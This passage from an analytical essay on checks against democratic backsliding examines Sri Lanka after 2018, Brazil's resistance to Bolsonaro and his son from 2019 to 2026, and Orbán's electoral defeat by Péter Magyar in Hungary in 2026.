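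The ruling had therefore kept the Rajapaksas out of power for only about a year. Had the January 2019 election gone ahead, they might well have won that too, given their success in the local elections. But they would have fought it from offices they had taken unlawfully, and later presidents would have learned that they could dissolve parliament whenever they liked.

Gotabaya Rajapaksa followed the rule that Sirisena had broken, dissolving parliament on 2 March 2020, just after the four and a half years had passed. The constitution also required the new parliament to meet within three months, but the pandemic delayed the election until August, and he governed without a parliament in the meantime. That time limit was as precise as the one in the 2018 case, but the Supreme Court dismissed the petitions against him at a preliminary stage. The pandemic was a much better justification than any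 Sirisena had.

The Rajapaksas' party came within a few seats of a two-thirds majority in August, while the UNP won a single seat. In October, parliament passed the Twentieth Amendment with the help of opposition defectors. It restored the president's power to dismiss the prime minister at will and let him dissolve parliament sooner, after two and a half years. The Supreme Court had required changes to the bill, and citizens kept the right to challenge a president's official acts. But most of the 2015 limits that the judges had upheld were gone within two years. Somer and McCoy still count Sri Lanka's recovery as sustained.

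An economic collapse brought down the Rajapaksas in 2022. The country ran short of fuel, medicine and foreign currency, and a protest movement known as the Aragalaya ("struggle") demanded that the family give up power. Mahinda resigned in May. In July crowds occupied the president's residence, and Gotabaya fled abroad and resigned. The Institute of South Asian Studies' *Sri Lanka's Evolving Crisis* (2023) lists the concentration of power among the causes of the crisis, alongside mismanagement and corruption. But far more people protested over the shortages than over the 2020 amendment.

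Parliament chose Wickremesinghe to finish Gotabaya's term, and in October 2022 it passed the Twenty-first Amendment, which restored some of the 2015 limits, including a stronger Constitutional Council. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the finance ministry, which Wickremesinghe headed while president, not to withhold money for local elections. The ministry did not release the money despite the order, and the elections took place only in May 2025.

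The Twenty-first Amendment also kept the shorter wait before a president could dissolve parliament. Anura Kumara Dissanayake, one of the petitioners against Sirisena in 2018, won the presidency in September 2024 and dissolved parliament almost immediately. The rule he had gone to court to defend would have required him to wait until February 2025 or get two-thirds of its members to agree.

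## Courts, party allies and commanders who would not go along: Brazil, 2019 to 2026

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, met resistance from many people and institutions, so it is harder to say who stopped him than in Sri Lanka, where the president gave way mainly because of one court and one rule. Judges suspended his decrees, Congress rejected his plan to change the voting system, and governors set their own pandemic rules. After he lost the 2022 election, his allies in Congress recognised the result within hours, and two of the three commanders of the armed forces refused to help him stay in office.

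### Several people who can each say no

An independent power holder is a person or body whose cooperation a leader needs but cannot command. Brazil had several, each able to block the president on at least some matters. Unlike mass resistance, this kind of opposition does not require a crowd, since a court can suspend a decree even when nobody is protesting. As with Israel's pilots, a few well-placed people may be enough to stop a leader.

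Suppose a plan needs the agreement of five people, each with a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If all five owe their jobs to the leader's party and follow its lead, they will probably decide the same way, and the chance rises to near 70%. The number of offices therefore matters less than whether the people in them decide independently.

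Blocking one step does not necessarily stop a president, who can write another decree and, over time, replace the people who block him. But Brazil's Supreme Court judges serve until they are 75, so Bolsonaro could appoint only two of the 11 in four years.

### Four years of blocked steps

Bolsonaro was a former army captain who admired the military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985. He started with little support in Congress. His party won 52 of the 513 seats in the Chamber of Deputies in 2018, about 10%, compared with 51% for PiS in Poland. He left the party after a year and governed without one until late 2021. He needed the Centrão to pass anything. This is a loose group of centre and right-wing parties that support most governments in return for jobs and money for their districts.

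Da Ros and Gehrke (2026), in *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice*, describe most of his term as a gradual power grab that kept running into obstacles. Melo and Pereira (2024), in *Why Didn’t Brazilian Democracy Die?*, cover many of the same events, though they draw different conclusions. The main attempts were:

| What Bolsonaro tried | Who blocked it |
| --- | --- |
| Cutting civil society's role in the councils that advise on policy | The Supreme Court limited the decree |
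| Appointing a new Federal Police chief, amid claims that he wanted to influence an inquiry into one of his sons | The Supreme Court suspended the appointment |
| Taking sole control of pandemic policy | The Supreme Court upheld the powers of states and cities, and governors used them |
| Adding printed ballots to the electronic voting system | The Chamber of Deputies |
| Removing the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes | The president of the Senate shelved the request |

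The printed ballots mattered most to Bolsonaro, who had spent years claiming that Brazil's voting machines were open to fraud. On the day of the vote in August 2021, armoured vehicles drove past the presidential palace and Congress. Deputies voted 229 to 218 in favour of the change, but a constitutional amendment needed 308 votes. According to Da Ros and Gehrke, Supreme Court judges had lobbied deputies to reject the amendment, in addition to issuing rulings.

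The Supreme Court also strengthened Bolsonaro's rivals. Its pandemic ruling let João Doria, the governor of São Paulo and a former Bolsonaro ally, move faster than the federal government on vaccines. In 2021 it ordered a reluctant Senate president to open an inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic, while more than 4,000 Brazilians were dying of Covid-19 each day. The televised hearings embarrassed Bolsonaro for months. His approval fell sharply, although the deaths and rising prices would have hurt him even without the hearings.

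The most important ruling came in 2021, when the Supreme Court annulled the corruption convictions that had kept former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva out of the 2018 election. It found that the wrong court had tried him and that the judge, Sergio Moro, had been biased. Moro had worked closely with the prosecutors and later became Bolsonaro's justice minister. The decision was legally defensible, but it reversed positions the Supreme Court itself had taken and gave Bolsonaro his strongest opponent.

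Judges did not always help the opposition. In late 2020 a divided Supreme Court barred Rodrigo Maia, a moderate, from another term as president of the Chamber. Arthur Lira, who was much closer to Bolsonaro, replaced him and could block any impeachment from starting.

Before 2019 the judiciary had backed the Car Wash investigation, which implicated dozens of members of Congress. Da Ros and Gehrke argue that, partly to keep Congress on its side, the Supreme Court let that investigation wither and, until Bolsonaro had left office, did little about a "secret budget" that gave legislators large sums with little oversight. Independent power holders have their own interests, and a leader can sometimes offer them more than his opponents can. The Centrão took Bolsonaro's budget money but still refused to give him control of the courts.

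### From the election to the riot

On 30 October 2022, the day of the election's second round, the Federal Highway Police stopped vehicles in areas where Lula was popular, which delayed voters. Moraes, who was then also president of the electoral court, ordered the police to stop, but they did so only after he threatened to arrest their chief. Lula's lawyers asked him to keep the polls open for two more hours. He refused, reportedly saying that a delay "was all the president wanted."

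Lula won by 50.9% to 49.1%, or about 2.1 million votes. Lira and several other Bolsonaro allies accepted the result that evening. They had good reason to, because many had just won their own seats on the same voting machines. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party had become the largest in the Chamber, with 99 deputies. When the party later asked the electoral court to throw out the second-round votes from about 60% of the machines, Moraes pointed out that voters had used them in the first round too, and told the party to include that round in its complaint. The party did not add the first round, which would have put its own seats at risk, and the court rejected the complaint and fined the party.

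The United States also made a self-coup less attractive. American officials had told Bolsonaro's aides and the armed forces for more than a year that they expected him to respect the election result. President Joe Biden congratulated Lula on election night.

Bolsonaro then showed the military commanders a plan to declare a state of emergency, annul the election and replace the electoral court with a body of senior officers, who would run a new vote. Some of the plotters also planned to kill Lula, Moraes and the vice-president-elect. The navy commander was willing to take part, but the army and air force commanders were not. Almost nobody outside the government knew about the meetings at the time, which matters for judging whether the plot could have been a trigger.

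Bolsonaro had chosen both commanders who refused. In March 2021 he had dismissed his defence minister for resisting the politicisation of the armed forces, and the three service chiefs had left together. Their replacements must have seemed safer to him, but the new head of the air force, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, became one of the main witnesses against him and wrote a book called *Eu Disse Não!* ("I Said No!"). NovoEste's *Ex-comandante da FAB rebate Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro's son Flávio has accused Baptista Júnior of campaigning for Lula, and that Baptista Júnior denies it.

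The army and air force commanders' refusal needed far fewer people than the Israeli reservists' refusal did, because a commander's decision determines what thousands of others do. This also made it fragile, because if the army commander had agreed with the navy commander, the air force alone would have had little chance of stopping them.

The generals were not consistent defenders of democracy either. Before the election, the armed forces mostly repeated Bolsonaro's doubts about the voting machines or kept quiet. Afterwards, they let his supporters camp outside their bases for two months and call for a coup. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping the chaos would lead the army to intervene. The army did not take power. The next day, the leaders of both houses of Congress, Supreme Court judges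 and state governors, including some who had supported Bolsonaro, walked through the capital with Lula.

### How great the danger was

Da Ros and Gehrke think that without the courts' decisions Bolsonaro would probably have stayed in power. Melo and Pereira argue that observers exaggerated the danger from the beginning. Brazilian presidents depend on coalitions in a Congress split among many parties, they share power with elected governors, and both Congress and the Supreme Court had grown stronger in the years before Bolsonaro. In their view, he lacked both the legal means and the political support to change the system. The obstacles also discouraged him from trying. For example, after the Senate shelved his request to remove Moraes, he dropped his plan to seek a second judge's removal.

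V-Dem's scores partly support Melo and Pereira. Brazil's liberal democracy score fell from 0.78 in 2015 to 0.51 in 2022, but two-thirds of that fall came before Bolsonaro took office. Melo and Pereira suspect that the experts who set the scores had become quicker to see democratic decline after Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016.

Their account is too generous to Bolsonaro in places. They write that he did not persecute journalists or opposition politicians, but Da Ros and Gehrke describe his police using a dictatorship-era national security law to investigate both. They write that he never proposed enlarging the courts, but he said in October 2022 that he was considering adding judges to the Supreme Court. Their claim that the losing party accepted the result is also a stretch, because the party had asked a court to discard most of the votes.

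Still, the two sides partly agree, because Melo and Pereira count the Supreme Court among the institutions that held Bolsonaro back. They disagree about whether Brazil needed the court to be so forceful. Many of his steps were blocked by ordinary means. Judicial review dealt with the decrees, and the printed-ballot proposal fell 79 votes short. The commanders refused in private, without a court order. But the army commander testified that he had warned Bolsonaro of the legal consequences, a warning that would have meant less if the judges had been timid.

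The best argument for acting forcefully is that the highway police ignored Moraes's first order. It is hard to know how many voters they would have stopped, but the election was close enough that the number could have mattered.

Melo and Pereira are probably right that Bolsonaro could not have dismantled Brazilian democracy in his first term. Their argument is less reassuring about a second term, which he would have won if about one voter in 100 had switched sides. Two more Supreme Court seats fell vacant in 2023, and filling them would have brought his appointees to four of the 11 justices, still short of a majority. But gradual power grabs often take longer than four years. Erdoğan had been in office for seven years before the 2010 referendum. Melo and Pereira acknowledge that nobody can observe a second term that didn't happen, though they cite research finding that only about a quarter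 of populist leaders who take office in democracies cause backsliding.

### The ban and the convictions

In June 2023 the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, by five votes to two. Before the election he had summoned foreign ambassadors to a meeting, broadcast on state television, and repeated his false claims about the voting machines. In 2021 the court had removed one of his allies from a state legislature for similar claims, so he had some warning.

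The criminal case took longer. The breakthrough came in late 2023, when Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid agreed to cooperate. Investigators also found drafts of the decree annulling the election, and the army and air force commanders confirmed that Bolsonaro had discussed the plan with them. On 11 September 2025 a panel of five Supreme Court judges convicted him and seven allies, by four votes to one on most counts, and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Three retired generals and an admiral received at least 19 years each.

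Two of the crimes Bolsonaro was convicted of, attempting a coup and attempting to abolish the democratic order by force, were defined in a law he had signed. Congress passed it in 2021 to replace the dictatorship's national security law, with many votes from outside the opposition.

Brazil had never punished anyone for a coup attempt, despite more than a dozen coups and attempts since 1889. Convictions are rare elsewhere too. Da Ros and Gehrke count only 11 former heads of government convicted of coups or self-coups since 1946.

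Foreign pressure now favoured Bolsonaro. Before the trial, President Donald Trump's administration imposed 50% tariffs on Brazilian goods, cancelled judges' visas and placed financial sanctions on Moraes. The judges convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and the administration lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

Bolsonaro's allies had more success in Congress. They could not get a full amnesty, but in December 2025 both houses passed a bill that would greatly shorten the time he had to spend in a closed prison. Lula vetoed it on 8 January 2026, the third anniversary of the riot. Both houses had passed the bill with more than the absolute majority needed to override a veto. How long Bolsonaro spends in prison therefore depends on politicians as well as judges.

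### The case against the Supreme Court

Many Brazilians, including some who do not support Bolsonaro, think the Supreme Court exceeded its powers. In March 2019 the court's president opened a criminal inquiry into threats and false stories about the judges, although prosecutors had not asked for one. He relied on an internal rule about crimes committed on the court's premises and picked Moraes to run the inquiry. The judges were therefore the victims, the investigators and the court that would hear the case. Within weeks, Moraes ordered a magazine to take down an article about the court's president, though he soon withdrew the order.

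In this and later inquiries, Moraes froze bank accounts, blocked people's social media and ordered arrests. Those arrested included Daniel Silveira, a sitting congressman who had posted a video attacking the judges. Moraes based that arrest order on the same national security law that Bolsonaro's police were using against the president's critics.

The 2025 trial raised further doubts. Moraes led the case even though the plotters had planned to kill him. Two of the other three judges who voted to convict had worked for Lula, Cristiano Zanin as his lawyer and Flávio Dino as his justice minister. The dissenter, Luiz Fux, argued that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction over Bolsonaro once he had left office. Because the case started in the country's highest court, Bolsonaro had no higher court to appeal to.

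The court's defenders reply that nobody else was going to act. Bolsonaro had appointed a prosecutor-general who was mostly loyal to him, so waiting for a request from prosecutors would have meant waiting until he left office. The full court upheld the 2019 inquiry by ten votes to one, and Congress approved Silveira's arrest. The defenders also argue that threats against a judge can't be enough to remove him from a case, because defendants could then choose their judges by threatening the others. They answer the charge of bias by noting that much of the strongest evidence came from Bolsonaro's own aide and from commanders he had appointed.

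This answer is fairly good for the years when Bolsonaro was president, but weaker for the period after December 2023, when Brazil had a new prosecutor-general who was willing to investigate him. Da Ros and Gehrke credit the courts with saving Brazilian democracy, but concede that many of the courts' decisions departed from normal standards of due process.

A more general worry is that the Supreme Court has become hard for anyone else to block. It can investigate, try politicians and overrule Congress, and three of its members sit on the seven-member electoral court. Only the Senate can remove the court's judges, and it has never done so. Bolsonaro's movement wants the Senate to start removing them, which would be a legitimate check on the court or the start of another power grab, depending on who used it.

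### The runoff of October 2026

Senator Flávio Bolsonaro ran for president in 2026 while his father was in prison. He finished ahead of Lula in the first round, and several Centrão parties endorsed him. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, a margin of more than 4 million votes.

The dispute that followed was about two extra hours of voting. Lula's campaign complained that a lack of buses was keeping people from the polls in cities such as Salvador and São Paulo. At 5.01 p.m., a minute after voting was due to end, Zanin ordered polling stations across the country to stay open until seven. Notimérica's *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales* (2026) reports that electoral prosecutors had opposed the extension. Thousands of voting machines had already shut down, and their software does not allow officials to reopen them, so only some voters got the extra time.

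Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would ask the courts to annul the election. He called Zanin "Lula's lawyer" and accused him of changing the rules during the game. Bolsonaro's own campaign had also asked for more time, but only for areas affected by rain, flooding and power cuts, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026).

He had a reasonable complaint about the order. Moraes had refused the same request in 2022 because he feared it would look partisan, and this time a judge who had once been Lula's lawyer granted it. Analysts quoted in the journalist Mendes's *Eleição ainda pode ser anulada?* (2026) thought there had been an infraction, but that the size of Lula's lead weakened the case for annulment. To change the result, the extension would have had to give Lula a net gain of more than 4 million votes in two hours, on a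 day when about 128 million people voted.

Lula's most useful witness was Kassio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed him to the Supreme Court in 2020, and in 2023 he had voted against banning Bolsonaro from office. He openly criticised Zanin's order, saying that nobody had ever extended voting in this way and that it had caused technical difficulties. But he also said it had not altered the result. His staff had held back the incoming results until seven so that nobody could see them early, and had needed to replace only 0.31% of the machines.

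Flávio Bolsonaro's allies left him almost as quickly as his father's had. Terra's *Centrão reconhece vitória de Lula e isola Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the leaders of several parties that had endorsed him congratulated Lula, though São Paulo's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, remained critical. Xinhua's *Flavio Bolsonaro drops bid to annul Brazil's presidential runoff* (2026) reports that by the next day the president of his party had recognised the result and Bolsonaro's lawyers had talked him out of seeking an annulment. He planned instead to accuse Lula's campaign of abusing its political and economic power.

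The United States did not help in 2026. Trump compared Lula's victory to Biden's in 2020 and suggested that "communists" do not give up power. The result stood anyway, which suggests that American support was not essential, though it may have been in 2022. A defeated challenger also has much less power to resist the result than a defeated president, and Flávio Bolsonaro could not give orders to the highway police or summon the commanders to a meeting.

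The armed forces had a routine job in the runoff, sending 25,000 troops to help secure the voting and the count in 306 municipalities (Peduzzi, 2026, *Forças Armadas mobilizam 25 mil militares para o segundo turno*). Before the vote, the political scientist João Roberto Martins Filho said that Lula's government had returned the military to its barracks and that Bolsonaro's movement had grown strong enough to do without it, in an interview published by Terra as *Bolsonarismo se fortaleceu tanto que não precisa mais dos militares* (2026). If he is right, the commanders may be a less important safeguard in future, because the movement would be trying to win elections and Senate seats.

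Judges have continued to reject claims of fraud. The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court judge Gilmar Mendes called them "in vain", pointing to audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States. On 4 December all seven members of the electoral court, including both of Jair Bolsonaro's appointees to the Supreme Court, approved Lula's campaign accounts. RedeTV!'s *Julgamento unânime do TSE destrava diplomação de Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reports that prosecutors and the court's technical staff had wanted the campaign to repay some money, but the judges disagreed. The court has also approved the vote totals and is due to certify Lula's victory on 10 December. His new term begins on 5 January.

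Both sides still face some legal risk. The day after the runoff, the media reported that Moraes had ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to hand over his passports in a separate money-laundering inquiry. The electoral court has allowed new cases against both presidential campaigns to go ahead, according to Veja's *O que significam as decisões do TSE sobre investigações* (2026). The lawsuit Flávio Bolsonaro planned against Lula is the same kind that ended in his father's ban.

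## A challenger from inside the ruling party: Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Jair Bolsonaro had four years in office, little support in Congress and a Supreme Court he could not replace. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years, and for most of that time his party, Fidesz, held the two-thirds of parliament it needed to change the constitution. Hungary has no upper house, and Fidesz could rewrite the rules governing any judge or president who got in its way. This left Orbán as well placed as any elected leader in the European Union to make himself impossible to vote out. He still lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a member of Fidesz for about twenty years before he left the party, and conceded the same evening.

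### How Fidesz protected itself

Fidesz won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010, as CIVICUS's *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy* recounts. In its first term it wrote a new constitution, restructured the Constitutional Court and redrew the electoral districts. It also chose the people who were supposed to supervise it, including those in the courts, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator, according to Hispán's report for the Council of Europe's observers, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026). Many subjects came under "cardinal laws", which take a two-thirds vote to change. A later government with an ordinary majority would have inherited Fidesz's appointees and been unable to change many of its laws.

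Hungary's parliament has 199 seats. Voters fill 106 of them in districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 from national party lists. According to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), rural districts, where Fidesz was strongest, had fewer voters than city districts, so winning a seat there took fewer votes. In 2024 parliament redrew many districts again and reduced the number in Budapest.

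Pro-government outlets made up over 80% of the traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the airtime in campaign news. Magyar's party, Tisza, received 29%, and most of that coverage was negative. In villages, mayors loyal to Fidesz had power over public-works jobs, and Scheppele reports that some of them bought votes or threatened to withhold benefits. The state also paid for billboards and mailings that repeated Fidesz's messages. Ten months before the vote, parliament abolished the limits on campaign spending.

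Officials ran the voting itself well. International observers rated 99% of the polling stations they visited positively, and ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026) found confidence in the register of voters living in the country. As in Poland, the ruling party could lose the election, though the tilt in its favor was considerably greater.

### Defeats with and without unity

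According to Common Dreams, Fidesz won 91% of the districts in 2014 with 45% of the vote. Its opponents had split, mainly between an alliance of left-wing parties and Jobbik, then a far-right party, so Fidesz won many districts where most people had voted against it. Much the same happened in 2018.

In 2022 six opposition parties united behind a joint list and a single candidate in each district. They ranged from the left to Jobbik, which had become more moderate. Their leader, Péter Márki-Zay, was a conservative mayor from a provincial town. The alliance won about 35% of the vote against 54% for Fidesz, which took 135 seats.

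The parties had united their leaders more successfully than their voters. Running separately in 2018, they had won about 2.7 million list votes in total, but the joint list won only about 1.9 million. Many Jobbik supporters would not vote for a list that included the left. CIVICUS adds that the coalition struggled to be coherent and that the government could portray it as a foreign-funded elite. The opposition was also unlucky, because Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the election and Orbán told voters that his opponents would drag Hungary into the war.

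The 2022 result shows that unity is not enough to win, but not that it is useless. Fidesz took 54% of the vote and would have beaten its opponents however they organized themselves. In 2026 opposition voters also concentrated on one party, Tisza. Most of the older parties stood aside for it, and Hispán counts only five national lists, the fewest since 1990. Separate lists suited the Polish opposition, but under Hungary's district system a divided opposition is at a severe disadvantage. In 2022 party leaders made a pact and hoped their voters would follow, whereas by 2026 most opposition voters had already chosen Tisza, and the other parties could either accept this or waste votes.

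### Magyar's break with Fidesz

In an insider defection, someone from a ruler's own side publicly breaks with him and works against him. Unlike refusal, this doesn't depend on withholding something the ruler needs. A defector knows how the organisation works, and the organisation's supporters find him harder to dismiss than a lifelong opponent. This could be as true of a company developing AI as of a political party.

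Magyar's opportunity came from a scandal. In February 2024 the press revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a state institution. Novák resigned, and Judit Varga, who had approved the pardon as justice minister, left politics. The scandal was especially damaging because Fidesz presented itself as the defender of children and families. Magyar, Varga's former husband, broke with the party that month. He then released a recording made during their marriage in which Varga described government interference in a corruption case. Journalists had reported on corruption for years, but Hungarians had not heard a former justice minister talk about it like this.

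He took over Tisza, a dormant party, and won about 30% of the vote in the European Parliament election that June. Hungarian prosecutors wanted to charge him with throwing someone's phone into the Danube after a quarrel in a bar, but the European Parliament refused to lift the immunity he had as a member.

Magyar was a conservative and stayed close to Fidesz's positions on many subjects. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, argues that rural voters in particular wanted a patriotic centre-right party. Magyar gave the kind of voters Svolik describes a way to punish Fidesz without voting for the left. This hurt the left, and the new parliament is the first since 1990 without a left-wing, liberal or green party (Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft, 2026).

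### Villages, leaks and fear

Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. Earlier opposition leaders had rarely campaigned outside the main cities. According to Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?*, local groups called "Tisza islands", only loosely attached to the party, reached voters in person and online. Their outreach partly made up for Magyar's absence from public television, which lasted until after the election.

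Other insiders spoke out in the last weeks of the campaign. Bence Szabó, a former police captain, described in a 90-minute interview how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza. To hide this, he said, the service had used a police unit that investigates child pornography against two of the party's IT specialists. Szilveszter Pálinkás, an army captain, then revealed that Orbán's son had proposed a military operation in Chad and had suggested that losing half the soldiers would be acceptable.

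Independent polls had shown Magyar ahead for months before these leaks, so they did not cause his lead and may partly have resulted from it, because breaking with a government is less dangerous when it looks likely to lose. After the election, documents leaked from one ministry after another, even though Orbán's people had ordered them shredded.

Ésik also describes how people in small places had hidden their opinions, keeping "carefully blank faces" and discussing politics only with those closest to them, because a local party boss could affect their jobs. As the rallies grew and Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary homes, people found that many of their neighbours agreed with them. Each person who spoke openly made it a little safer for the next, which eased the coordination problem village by village.

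This account is plausible, but it rests mostly on the impressions of people who wanted Magyar to win. The ballot was secret, and the polls had picked up Tisza's support, so many people must have been willing to tell a stranger how they would vote. Fear probably did more to stop people from campaigning against Fidesz than from voting against it.

### From 53% of the vote to 141 seats

Turnout reached a record 79.6%. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives the final results:

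| Party | List votes | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 141 | 70.9% |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 52 | 26.1% |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 6 | 3.0% |

Tisza's seat count rose from 138 in early reports to 141 in the final count. Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) explains that officials still had to process postal votes and votes cast away from home after the early reports. Scheppele had expected these votes to cost Tisza a seat or two, and Fidesz did win 84% of the postal vote, according to Diplomacy & Trade (2026).

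If Hungary had divided all 199 seats in proportion to votes among the three parties above the threshold, Tisza would have won about 109, a comfortable majority but 24 short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

The districts made up the difference. On election night Tisza had won 93 of the 106, or 88%, with about 55% of the district vote, so it needed only 40 of the 93 list seats to reach two-thirds. Fidesz's own electoral map had become dangerous to it. A party that leads by ten points in each of ten districts wins all ten, but if 6% of the voters in each district switch to its rival, it loses all ten.

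Another rule helps the winner. Votes for candidates who lose a district go to their party's national list, a fairly common way of compensating losers. Under Fidesz's system, the winner's party list also receives the votes its candidate did not need to win. If Tisza beat Fidesz in a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, Fidesz's list gained 20,000 votes, while Tisza gained the seat and 9,999 list votes, the margin minus one. A rough calculation suggests that this rule was worth only a handful of seats to Tisza, and that most of the party's advantage came from the districts themselves.

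The same electoral system had given Fidesz 68% of the seats for 54% of the vote in 2022. Sadurski (2026) compares the two elections in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* and concludes that "only the names of the parties change."

### Why Orbán lost

Orbán seems to have lost part of his base. In the official counts, Fidesz's list vote fell from about 3.06 million in 2022 to 2.46 million, a loss of one-fifth. Ésik, whose lower figure for 2022, 2.8 million, seems to leave out the postal votes, thinks that Orbán kept his base and that previously passive citizens outvoted it. But if Fidesz had kept all its 2022 votes, the higher turnout would have cut its share from 54% to about 48%, a drop well under half the size of the actual one. Lost supporters therefore contributed much more to Orbán's defeat than to PiS's.

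Most explanations begin with the economy. Hungary had the EU's highest inflation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and CIVICUS cites a growth forecast of just 0.4% for 2025. Political Capital argues that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that most people supported it, and that economic crises made this impossible. But hardship alone seems not to have been enough, since inflation peaked at over 25% in early 2023, a year before Magyar broke with Fidesz, and the older opposition parties gained little from it.

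Corruption was not new either, but as Eurac Research points out, it became harder to ignore when ordinary people were getting poorer while Orbán's circle built mansions. Magyar linked the two complaints by telling voters that their hospitals were bad because other people had taken the money.

The frozen EU funds reinforced this message, since Magyar, unlike Orbán, could promise to get them released. CIVICUS is sceptical of the EU's part in the result. In December 2023 the Commission released around $12 billion, apparently in exchange for Orbán lifting a veto on aid to Ukraine. Still, the freeze probably hurt Fidesz, much as it had hurt PiS.

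The most convincing explanation is that economic trouble gave conservative voters a reason to leave Fidesz and Magyar gave them an acceptable alternative. They could switch without caring much about the Constitutional Court. Scheppele calls the vote a contest between democracy and autocracy, and many of Magyar's left-wing and liberal supporters saw it that way. But Chatham House, in *Hungary election* (2026), doubts that voters rejected Orbán's way of governing as clearly as they rejected Orbán himself.

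### The argument that Orbán was never an autocrat

One could argue that Orbán's defeat shows he was never an autocrat, because autocrats do not lose elections and then leave office. His admirers have long described him as doing what voters wanted. The European Conservative's *Trojan Horse* says he governed "in strong obedience to the popular will."

Hungary was indeed very different from Belarus or Russia, but V-Dem's label for it, "electoral autocracy", never implied that Orbán could not lose. Hispán uses the term for a system in which voters can still change the government but the ruling party has entrenched advantages through the media, public money and the rules. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, takes the election result as evidence that such governments can be more vulnerable than they appear.

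This reply could be too convenient. If the label fits a government whether it wins or loses, no election result can refute it. A better test is how the government behaved before the vote. It used public television and state money against its opponents, and if Szabó's account is right, its intelligence service tried to plant agents in the main opposition party. Tisza still won by almost 15 points, but a less popular challenger could have lost this election but won a fair one.

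### What the new government has undone

Magyar's government took office on 12 May and forced out a hostile president, Tamás Sulyok, within about two months, whereas Tusk's coalition in Poland has faced hostile presidents with a veto for three years. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, had expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to stall the most important reforms. She had also warned that, under the constitution, two of the three members of a budget council, all chosen under Orbán, could veto the budget, and that the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by 31 March.

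Parliament removed most of these obstacles on 13 July, when it passed the seventeenth amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the vote, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes the amendment and much of the rest of the programme:

| What Fidesz left | What the new government did |
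| --- | --- |
| President Sulyok, elected in 2024 for five years | Ended his term by constitutional amendment |
| A Constitutional Court of Fidesz appointees | Shortened terms from 12 years to nine and restored a retirement age of 70, which removed four of the 15 judges, including the court's president |
| The budget council's veto | Abolished it |
| Cardinal laws on public finances and state assets | Let ordinary majorities change them |
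| Public television and radio loyal to Fidesz | Replaced the management and suspended the news for several days, then resumed it under new editorial rules |
| Frozen EU funds | Agreed reforms with the European Commission in return for the gradual release of €16.4 billion |
| Universities controlled by foundations | Announced plans to abolish the foundations |

The government also set up an office to recover public assets and moved to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates the misuse of EU money. The prosecutor general resigned after Magyar repeatedly told him to.

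### A majority that can amend the constitution alone

The speed of these changes worries some people who were glad to see Orbán go. Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform* reports that Amnesty International's Hungarian branch wanted parliament to use the existing impeachment procedure against Sulyok instead of changing the constitution to remove him. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee objects in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) that the public had five days to comment, when even an ordinary bill requires at least eight. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, sent a delegation on 2 July and was due to consider the case in October (Verfassungsblog, 2026), but parliament voted 11 days after the visit.

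*'Restoring' the Rule of Law*, in the pro-Orbán European Conservative, goes further and argues that Fidesz never even considered removing a president this way when it came to power. But Orbán's government cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, in 2011. Baka is now Hungary's president; parliament elected him by 140 votes to 6, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Hungary's Next Steps*.

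The government's defenders have a strong practical argument that if it had left Fidesz's appointees in place, it might have ended up like Poland's government or lost office over a vetoed budget. Some of the changes also restrict Magyar himself. An amendment passed in June limits prime ministers to eight years in office, the Constitutional Court can again fully review budget and tax laws, and the next government will need fewer two-thirds votes to undo what this one does.

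Other changes are harder to separate from Tisza's interests. The eight-year limit on prime ministers counts earlier terms, so it bars Orbán from returning to the office. From the next election, nobody may serve more than 12 years in parliament, again counting past terms. That will exclude many Fidesz members but hardly affects Tisza, which had no seats before 2026. Term limits are a respectable check on power, but Fidesz also defended its changes one at a time by pointing to other democracies with similar rules.

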